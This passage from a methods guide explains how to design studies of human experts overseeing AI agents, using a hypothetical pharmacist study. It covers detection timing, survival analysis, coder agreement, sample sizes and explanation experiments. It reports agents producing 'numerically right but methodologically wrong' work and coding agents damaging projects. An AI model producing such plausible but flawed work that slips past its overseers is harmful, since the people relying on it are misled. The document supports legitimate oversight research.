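The researchers have to look at more than the final prescription to decide which interventions were needed. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the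 answer fell within the permitted range. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

The lead researcher also described a fault that is harder to see. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. For a related task, the researcher had a quick check, which was to plot the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs and see whether they alternated. That would expose many mistakes, but it would miss labels that were all one frame out, because the legs would still alternate.

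The hospital's agent could likewise use the wrong patient's weight and still arrive at the right dose. A pharmacist would be right to stop it, even though the error would not have harmed this patient. The panel should therefore judge the agent's steps as well as its prescriptions, and give such cases their own code.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what it does and have control over it. Researchers can use these conditions to classify misses. A pharmacist may not have known that the later note overrides the earlier one, may never have seen the later note, or may have been unable to stop the agent in time. The laboratory team reviewed runs afterwards, so the fieldwork doesn't show whether anyone watching live would have caught these faults.

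Some interventions are necessary even when both the result and the method are sound. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), the research institute Ai2 describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists, who wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had accessed. Ai2 groups their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, and concludes that even a correct result may be unusable if the agent opened files without authorization. By that standard, a pharmacist should stop an agent that opens a patient record it has no reason to read.

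In the interviews, scientists said what they would want to check, which may be more than they would check on a busy day. The interviews are still a good reason to have working pharmacists, rather than the agent's developers, decide in advance when an intervention is needed.

### Detection without prevention

In the blood thinner case, the pharmacist detected the error but didn't prevent its consequence. Detection took 11 − 4 = 7 minutes, but the window for prevention was only 9 − 4 = 5 minutes. If the agent always sent the prescription after 5 minutes, a new screen that cut the average detection time from 12 minutes to 7 would look like a large improvement but wouldn't prevent any consequences.

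The researchers should time the pharmacist's response from when evidence of the error first appears on the pharmacist's screen. If the agent drops the drug at minute 4 but doesn't display the change until minute 8, the pharmacist has only one minute left to prevent the harm, and failing to do so is weak evidence of inattention.

Researchers should also separate when an expert notices a problem from when they act on it. The pharmacist may have become suspicious at minute 8, then spent three minutes checking the notes or looking for the stop button before intervening. A better explanation might shorten the checking, but it won't shorten the search for the button. Eye tracking and logs of opened notes give a rough idea of when the pharmacist became suspicious.

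Harm also varies in severity. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: wasted effort or lost trust, damage that is easy to reverse, and damage that is hard to reverse. If the pharmacist phones the outside pharmacy before the patient collects the tablets, the patient may be fine. Coders should record this as recovery, not prevention, because it depends on someone answering the phone.

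### Time to detection when some errors are never caught

An error that nobody catches has no detection time. Leaving such errors out of the average makes overseers look faster than they are, and it can make the better group look slower than the other. If explanations help pharmacists catch difficult errors, even late, that others miss, those catches will raise the group's average detection time.

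Survival analysis solves this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so that nobody knows how long they will survive. An error still uncaught when observation ends is "censored", meaning that the researchers know only that detection would have taken longer than the time they observed. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all detection times up to t

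S(t) is the share of errors still uncaught at time t. dᵢ is the number of errors caught at the i-th detection time, and nᵢ is the number that were uncaught and still under observation just before it.

Suppose ten sessions each contain one error and are scheduled to run for 15 minutes after it. Pharmacists catch six errors, after 1, 3, 4, 4, 7 and 12 minutes. One session crashes after 2 minutes with its error uncaught, and three errors are still uncaught at the end.

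| Minutes since the error | Uncaught and under observation | Caught at this time | Share still uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.34 |

The six catches took 5.2 minutes on average, but the median detection time for all errors is 7 minutes, which is when the share still uncaught first drops below half. Pharmacists detect 66% of the errors within 15 minutes, but if the irreversible step always comes five minutes after the error, they prevent an estimated 44% of the consequences.

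The method assumes that sessions cut short would otherwise have gone like the rest. That is reasonable when a crash ends the session, but not when a pharmacist gives up and leaves. To estimate prevention when the irreversible step comes at different times in different sessions, researchers should treat that step as a competing event and estimate the share of errors that pharmacists catch before it. They should never treat the step as censoring when estimating prevention, because that would estimate how many errors pharmacists would catch if the step never came.

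Researchers often compare groups with a Cox model, which estimates how much faster one group catches the errors that remain. The model has to account for repeated sessions by the same pharmacist. Researchers should also plot the share of errors each group has caught over time, because a single ratio can hide how the difference between groups changes. For example, if explanations speed up the easy catches but leave the hard errors uncaught, the two curves will separate early and meet again later.

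A pharmacist who stops every session after one minute will have short detection times even without noticing any errors. The test therefore needs to include some sessions without errors, and coders have to check that the pharmacist stopped because of the error and not for another reason, such as the agent being slow.

### Agreement between two coders

Whether an intervention was needed is a matter of judgment, so two people should code the events independently. Baumann and colleagues did this in three stages. Two coders first refined the rules on 10 user messages until they agreed on all of them. They then coded 90 more separately, the only stage that measures agreement. They gave the same label to 80 of these when choosing among four categories, and to 85 when deciding only whether a message was pushback. Finally, they discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each message.

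Two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the four categories, Baumann and colleagues report a κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa (κ) can be low even when coders nearly always agree. Suppose two coders each judge 100 interventions and agree on 92. If each marks half of the interventions as needed, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.84. If each marks 94 as needed, chance agreement is about 89% and κ is only 0.29. Tang and colleagues reported plain percentage agreement for this reason.

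But the low κ in the second case does reveal a problem. Of the 10 interventions that at least one coder called unneeded, the two coders agreed on only 2. The hospital therefore can't yet use their labels to estimate how often pharmacists interrupt sound work. Researchers should report percentage agreement, κ and the full table of the two coders' labels.

Some fields are harder to code than others. Tang and colleagues' two coders agreed in 92% of cases on whether the log showed that a problem was resolved, but in only 71% on how bad the damage was and 65% on its cause. In the pharmacist study, the coders should judge whether an intervention was reasonable without knowing how the session ended and, where possible, without seeing the agent's explanation, which could reveal the pharmacist's group.

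### Where people step in

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. The pushback figure is rough because a language model labeled the messages, and its pushback labels matched the human coders' final decisions only 79% of the time.

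Users interrupt disproportionately often when the agent moves from planning to acting. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish its plan and prepare to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Users may be redirecting the agent before it changes anything, while there is nothing to undo. The agent may also be waiting for approval at that point, in which case some of these interruptions are rejected plans.

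Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, according to gu-log. New users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and gu-log reports that this share also rises with experience, to more than 40%.

These figures suggest that people move from checking each action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. New users may interrupt less partly because they can refuse an action when the agent asks permission. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who use an agent for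 hundreds of sessions probably also differ from those who give up early.

Subject expertise seems to matter once things go wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions. Among those that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison is partly circular, because the model that rated expertise considered whether the user tended to correct the agent.

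Fewer objections don't necessarily mean safer work. Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions. They found 0.132 breakdowns per turn when people used an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger tasks. But when command-line agents did damage something, the damage was more likely to affect the wider project (31% against 13%) or outside systems (8% against 2%). The two settings also involved different agents and tasks.

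Most of the 16,118 breakdowns (90.5%) led to nothing worse than lost effort or trust, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But the model-assigned severity labels matched the human experts' labels just 64% of the time. The finding that 91% of the visible fixes came after the user objected is largely a product of the method, because Tang and colleagues identified breakdowns by looking for objections. They would not have counted an error that the agent fixed unprompted.

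### An experiment on planning and execution

Logs can't show what would have happened if people had not intervened. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 crowd workers and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a plan and carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or replace each action, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six original plans were correct and three were flawed.

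Participants intervened a lot. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 did, and between them they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Of the 124 who could change actions, 114 did, specifying an action themselves 445 times and giving the agent feedback 254 times. All this made no clear difference to the results overall:

| | Could not change actions | Could change actions |
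|---|---|---|
| Could not edit the plan | 54% of tasks correct | 53% |
| Could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Letting people intervene helped on some tasks and hurt on another, which is not visible in the averages. In a currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one. Letting people edit the plan raised success from 0% to 10–13%. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. People who could change its actions succeeded 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for people who couldn't. But in an alarm-setting task with a correct plan, success was lower when people could edit the plan (75–82%) than when they couldn't (89–95%).

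Under the coding scheme, most of the needed interventions on the currency and travel tasks never happened or didn't work, and some of the unneeded ones on the alarm task made things worse. He et al. don't report which individual edits helped, so readers can't tell how many of the 394 deletions were mistakes. The results also make the field data on interruptions harder to interpret, because intervening at the planning stage is early enough to prevent harm but can also spoil a good plan.

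Involvement didn't improve trust calibration either. In the currency task, 80–89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it, although it never produced the right result. However, the calibration measure has a weakness, because He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. In the credit card task, the agent reached the right result 78% of the time with a flawed plan and no human involvement, so people who expected it to succeed were usually right.

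All three flawed plans were for tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of perceived risk. Participants also had little at stake, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and pharmacists checking medicines would probably edit more carefully.

### Using logs and experiments together

Logs record what people do in their own work, with real deadlines and consequences, but they rarely show which interventions were needed. For example, the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission requests doesn't show how many of those requests should have been rejected. A rule-based imitation of logged interventions would therefore copy users' failures to intervene as well as their correct interventions. Logs also omit what people do outside the logged system, such as fixing the agent's work by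 hand.

The *SWE-chat* data may be missing failed sessions that users abandoned entirely, because the tool behind it saves a session only if the user keeps some of the work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

Researchers can estimate how many needed interventions were missed by having an expert panel review a random sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 sessions, with at most one error in each, and pharmacists intervene in 60 of them. The panel finds that 40 of these interventions were needed. It then reviews 100 of the other 940 sessions and finds 5 errors that should have been stopped, which suggests about 47 across the 940. The pharmacists' estimated catch rate is 40 ÷ (40 + 47) = 46%.

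That estimate is imprecise because the sample contains only 5 errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 66%, and the panel may have missed errors too. An experiment with planted errors gives a more precise estimate, but under less natural conditions. The hospital can make the experiment more realistic by planting the kinds of error the panel found in the logs. It can then add a few invented patients with these errors to the live queue to test whether pharmacists catch them during ordinary work.

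## Recruiting domain experts and deciding how many are needed

A pharmacist's licence doesn't guarantee skill at checking discharge prescriptions. Lester and colleagues recruited licensed pharmacists through two professional networks. Of the 30 who completed the trial, 15 worked in community pharmacies and only 6 in hospitals. That mix suited a test of checking pills against photographs. But in the discharge study, a pharmacist who hasn't interpreted a kidney test for years might miss the gabapentin error no matter how good the explanation is.

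For a study of oversight, expertise means skill at the task itself, which researchers can test by having people do the task without AI. Researchers should also record job title, years of experience, experience with AI and self-rated skill, but none of these can replace this test.

### Testing skill without AI

Before the main study, each pharmacist could review ten prescriptions with known answers and no agent. A test this short measures skill only roughly. A pass mark of six would exclude about 15% of pharmacists who would get 70% right in the long run, and let in about 17% of those who would get only 40%. The researchers should set a low pass mark that excludes only people who clearly can't do the task, and use everyone else's score in the analysis.

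The ten prescriptions must not reappear in the main study. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. When they used the same cases to measure both unaided skill and the benefit of AI, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. A radiologist who misreads an X-ray partly through bad luck will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI, and that improvement looks like a benefit of the AI.

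Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools didn't reliably predict who benefited either. So the hospital shouldn't expect its test to show which pharmacists explanations will help most. The test can only confirm that participants can do the job.

Experience may matter more when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging tutors' responses, novices relied too much on the AI, while experts sometimes rejected its correct suggestions. If experts resist good advice as well as bad, they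 could be less often misled by a faulty AI and still gain no more from AI on average than less experienced people, which would fit both radiology results.

### Why crowd workers can't stand in for experts

Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay users or crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. These participants are much easier to recruit than pharmacists, but they lack the knowledge to check an explanation. If the agent gives a fluent reason for taking methotrexate daily, a layperson can judge only whether the reason sounds sensible, whereas a pharmacist knows the dose is wrong. An explanation that misleads most crowd workers may therefore not fool pharmacists. On the other hand, an explanation that points to a particular lab result helps only people who can interpret it.

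Experts may also want different explanations than trainees do. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), experienced workers wanted brief signals to quickly support or challenge their judgment. Detailed explanations slowed them down, while trainees could find brief ones insufficient.

Experts can be influenced despite their knowledge. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents' valuations followed the altered prices as closely as students' did, but most of the agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it. Asking experts such as pharmacists whether an explanation swayed them is therefore no substitute for comparing those who saw the explanation with those who didn't.

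Experts also work under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants abandoned correct first estimates after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. They didn't do this more often when time was short, but the estimates they switched to were further from the truth. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

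Results from crowd workers could underestimate or overestimate how well experts would perform, and researchers can't tell which without testing experts. Crowd workers can still help researchers find confusing instructions before running the study with pharmacists, who are scarce.

### How experts and novices delegate to agents

The studies above tested advice on single judgments. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using an agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. Five of the participants were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes for the task, which the company had used in hiring.

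As the instructions pointed out, the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a proxy. Without guidance, the agent would build this proxy from the same columns it then used to make predictions. The model's accuracy would be around 90% or more, but this score would be meaningless because the model was partly predicting its own inputs.

People who delegated more finished more:

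| | Left the building to the agent (13 people) | Steered the method themselves (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the group | 3 | 5 |
| Average share of the task completed | 68% | 27% |
| Average validity score | 52% | 62% |

The remaining participant refused to build anything. Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on completion, because only 17 people produced enough work to score for validity and a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The link between delegation and understanding was much stronger, with people who stayed more involved better able to explain their own model afterwards (ρ = 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank). One designer completed the whole task with just two prompts to the agent but could not answer any of the questions about the result.

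Experts scrutinised the agent more often than non-experts, and the only four people who both steered the method and challenged the agent's output at review were experts. But three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of the three had handed the work to several subagents and run out of time before reading the result. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had the circular stand-in, and none of them noticed it, although four of them were experts.

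Ma and colleagues identified experts with a questionnaire about experience and confidence, and three of the eight did not work as data scientists. Some may have been more confident than skilled. Participants also checked a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI, but only after the main task, and Ma and colleagues didn't use the results to define expertise. In that exercise, nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship where the reported correlation was practically zero (−0.005). As with the gabapentin error, finding this one required comparing the text with the evidence.

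The time limit probably made working carefully look like more of a disadvantage than it is, since job applicants originally had several days. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is far larger but observational. Sessions by users whom a model rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, so most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Job title mattered less, with people in software-related occupations succeeding in 34% of sessions that produced code and everyone else in 29%. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject, but experts may still have chosen more manageable problems. The expertise ratings are partly circular here too.

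Each prompt from Anthropic's experts led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices, so these experts delegated more per instruction, while Ma and colleagues' experts mostly delegated less. Familiarity could explain the difference. One expert told Ma and colleagues that they read only the agent's summaries in daily work, but would start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. The pharmacists should therefore get plenty of practice with the agent before the main study, or the results may reflect their caution with a new tool.

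### Calculating the number of pharmacists

Suppose pharmacists catch 50% of the planted errors without explanations, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65%. They set the significance level at 5% and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If every decision were independent, each group would need this many decisions on faulty changes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

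The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Each pharmacist sees eight planted errors, so 21 pharmacists per group would seem to be enough.

However, decisions by the same pharmacist resemble each other because some pharmacists are more careful or less hurried than others. Eight decisions from one pharmacist are therefore less informative than one decision from each of eight. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (each pharmacist catches either every error or none). With an ICC of 0.2 and an average catch rate of 50%, most pharmacists' true catch rates would lie between about 28% and 72%.

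*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for studies that randomise whole groups of students, and it works equally well for groups of decisions by one person:

Design effect = 1 + ICC × (decisions per person − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4

The study therefore needs 167 × 2.4 ≈ 400 decisions per group, or about 50 pharmacists in each. With 21 pharmacists per group, it would have only a 44% chance of detecting the rise. With 25, who would make 200 decisions, the chance would be about 50%.

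The answer depends heavily on the ICC:

| ICC | Pharmacists needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 65 |

Most intraclass correlations in educational research are between 0 and 0.2, so 0.2 is a fairly cautious assumption, but pharmacists may differ from each other more than classes do. Raising the number of planted errors to 16 per pharmacist would only reduce the requirement from 50 pharmacists to 42, and no number of errors would bring it below 34.

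Five groups of 50 would require 250 pharmacists. Lester and colleagues took about five months to get complete data from 30, and *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) took about nine months to test 50. At either pace, the hospital would need more than three years. Recruiting across several hospitals at once could be much faster. If the researchers still can't find 250 people, they should drop some groups and keep the others at full size. Keeping only the output-only and explanation groups would require 100 pharmacists.

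This calculation covers only the share of errors caught. A test of the change in d′ must also account for uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. If false-alarm rates varied between pharmacists as much as catch rates do, and independently of them, a study with 50 pharmacists per group would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the corresponding change in d′. The problem is smaller if pharmacists differ mainly in how readily they reject, because this difference moves both rates in the same direction.

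No simple formula handles all this, so the researchers should simulate the study. They repeatedly generate data for imaginary pharmacists, analyse each dataset as they plan to analyse the real one, and count how often they detect the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a model to pilot data from 57 people, simulated studies of 100 to 500 participants, and found that 300 would give more than 80% power.

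### Generalising to other errors

Fifty pharmacists per group may be enough to generalise to other pharmacists, but eight errors are too few to conclude much about other errors. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) recommends treating the cases as a sample too, even when researchers didn't select them at random, because they could have chosen different ones. A mixed-effects model, such as the regression for d′, does this. Lester and colleagues' model allowed for differences between pharmacists but not between images. Their finding about the AI's wrong approvals comes from only two images, so a different pair might have reversed it.

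More pharmacists can't make up for too few cases. *Power contours* (2019) points out that the number of cases and the variation between them limit a study's power even with infinitely many participants. Suppose explanations raise catch rates by 15 percentage points on average, but the benefit varies between errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for eight errors could then be about 10 points too high or too low, however many pharmacists take part:

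1.96 × 15 ÷ √8 ≈ 10

With 32 errors, the margin falls to about 5 points. The researchers could prepare four sets of 40 patients, with eight different errors in each set, and use every set equally often in every group. The expert panel would have four times as much work, but each pharmacist would still review 40 cases.

*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people who each respond to 40 items. The pharmacist study would have 400 decisions on faulty changes per group. The recommendation doesn't transfer directly to studies of catching errors, but a study with only eight errors should at least report the result for each one.

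### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, every participant works under both conditions, in random order. Researchers compare each pharmacist's results under the two conditions, so differences in skill between pharmacists cancel out. If each pharmacist reviewed 40 cases with explanations and 40 different cases without, about 20 pharmacists could be enough to detect the rise from 50% to 65%. The number would be closer to 30 if the benefit varied between pharmacists with a standard deviation of 15 points. A design with two separate groups would need 100 pharmacists in total.

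The risk is carry-over, when the first condition changes how people behave in the second. A pharmacist who notices that an explanation cites an outdated kidney test may check test dates in every later case. If the cases without explanations come second, that pharmacist will do better on them than they otherwise would have, and the benefit of explanations will look smaller than it is.

A break between sessions reduces carry-over from remembering particular cases. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for companies testing software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, recommends waiting at least four weeks before showing people the same cases again. Rosbach and colleagues waited two weeks. All their participants also worked without AI first, so practice could account for part of the improvement with AI. Even a long break won't make pharmacists forget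 what they have learned about how the agent fails.

Kim and colleagues gave every pharmacist three blocks of 100 pill checks, two with different kinds of AI help and one without, and divided the six possible orders almost evenly among the pharmacists. Adding order to their model of trust did not significantly improve the model. This is weak evidence that order didn't affect trust, since a test with 50 people can easily miss a modest effect.

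Separate groups are the safer design for the pharmacist study because explanations are partly meant to teach people about the agent, and pharmacists could carry that knowledge into later sessions without explanations. If the hospital can't recruit enough pharmacists for separate groups and has to use a crossover, each set of cases should appear equally often with and without explanations. The researchers should also report the first session's results separately, because no earlier session could have affected them.

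### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing a dated plan for a study before seeing its data. Oversight studies need it because they measure many outcomes, including catches, false alarms, accuracy, time and cognitive load. If explanations had no effect and researchers tested ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

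Besides the main outcome and the cost ratio, the pharmacist study's plan should fix which two groups the researchers will compare, the pass mark for the unaided test, the rules for excluding people, the number of pharmacists and the statistical model. The FDA also asks companies to specify what they will do if their statistical assumptions are wrong.

A comparison can be planned in advance and still not be a fair test. Kim and colleagues planned to compare trust after the AI challenged a pharmacist's decision with trust after it did not respond. They called the comparison exploratory because the AI responded only when it disagreed, so the pharmacists' own answers, rather than random assignment, determined which cases fell into each group.

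### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose a study with 12 pharmacists per group finds that explanations raise the catch rate by 3 percentage points, and the difference is not significant. With an ICC of 0.2, the 95% interval would run from about −19 to +25 points. The study could not rule out a large harm or a large benefit, so it would be wrong to report that explanations "made no difference."

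*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim that an effect is too small to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, say 10 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a benefit of 10 points or more and one to reject a harm of 10 points or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10, and the researchers can treat the two screens as practically equivalent.

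With 50 pharmacists per group and catch rates near 50%, the 90% interval extends about 9 points on either side of the observed difference. The study would just pass the equivalence test if that difference were zero, but would fail if it were 2 points. It would need nearly 130 pharmacists per group to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when explanations truly have no effect. Widening the limits to 15 points would reduce this to just under 60, but a hospital might well care about a difference within those limits, such as 12 more errors caught in every 100.

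The limits should come from the consequences of the decision. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, where 9 mm is the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. For the hospital, the limit might be the number of extra errors caught that would justify the time pharmacists spend reading explanations. The researchers have to set the limit before they see the results, because afterwards they could choose one just wide enough to pass.

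### What 12 experts can still teach

Many researchers will find only a dozen suitable experts. Splitting them into two groups of six would be a poor use of so few people, because the difference in catch rates would have a margin of error of about 31 points. Even if all 12 used the same screen and caught half the errors, the interval for their catch rate would run from about 34% to 66%.

A small study is better at finding common problems than at measuring average effects. If one pharmacist in five misreads a confidence score as the probability of harm, a study of 12 pharmacists has a 93% chance of including at least one who does. Asking the pharmacists to think aloud would show whether they never opened the record, or opened it and misunderstood the later test. But a problem that none of the 12 has could still affect up to about 22% of pharmacists.

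Near-unanimous results are informative even with 12 experts. If 11 of the 12 miss the same error, then very likely more than 60% of the pharmacists who will do the job would miss it too, provided the 12 are typical of them. The FDA warns that a few people with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not represent all of a system's users, so the 12 should come from several hospitals.

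The same 12 can help prepare the main study by finding planted errors that are far too easy and sound changes that the panel misjudged. They can't take part in the main study, because they will have seen the cases. They are also too few to estimate the ICC reliably, so the researchers should plan for a range of values, such as 0.1 to 0.3, whatever the pilot suggests.

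## Whether explanations help people judge AI advice

In most experiments on AI explanations, an AI gives one recommendation about one case, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a person decides whether to follow it. A pharmacist who reviews a finished prescription change is in much the same position.

### Explanations that made people agree

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed those experiments and found that the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better than its users, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often.

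Bansal and colleagues matched their AI's accuracy to people's. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged beer or book reviews, or answered law school admission test questions. Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

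That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on it less. But each task included only seven or eight wrong recommendations, and a different set might have changed the pattern.

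They also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't rise significantly. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw a version of these explanations written by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group wasn't significantly more accurate.

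### Explanations that made checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task on which explanations did reduce overreliance. In five studies, 731 crowd workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

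The first study compared the suggestion alone with the suggestion plus the highlighted path, in mazes of three sizes. The estimates are in the units of the statistical model, where 0 means no difference:

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance with the path | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

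Explanations showed a clear benefit only in the hard mazes, and a later study with new participants found the same benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the result for easy mazes as confirming that explanations make no difference there, but the interval is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one in hard mazes.

The other studies changed the explanation or the reward. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

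Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a choice between costs and benefits. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking cheap enough to be worth the trouble. A simple version of the rule is to check when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × cost of missing it > effort of checking

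Suppose a pharmacist would spend up to 30 minutes to avoid missing an error, a fifth of the agent's changes are faulty, and a check catches 90% of faults. A check is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes of the pharmacist's time. Working out the dose from scratch takes eight minutes, so the pharmacist accepts the change unchecked. If the explanation points to the right page of the record and cuts the work to two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. But if only one change in a hundred is faulty, a check is worth about 16 seconds, so even a two-minute check takes too long. An explanation that helps in a study with many planted errors could therefore fail to help on a ward where errors are rarer.

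The account also explains why Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit. Reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much thought as answering the question, so the explanation saves little effort. But the account doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong answers on two of the tasks, because overreliance should have stayed the same if explanations had only failed to make checking easier.

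The explanations themselves probably persuaded people. Highlighting the positive words in a mostly negative beer review supports the wrong answer without revealing the mistake. When an explanation shows a path that goes through a wall, however, anyone who sees the wall can tell that the path is wrong.

### Reviews of studies with clinicians

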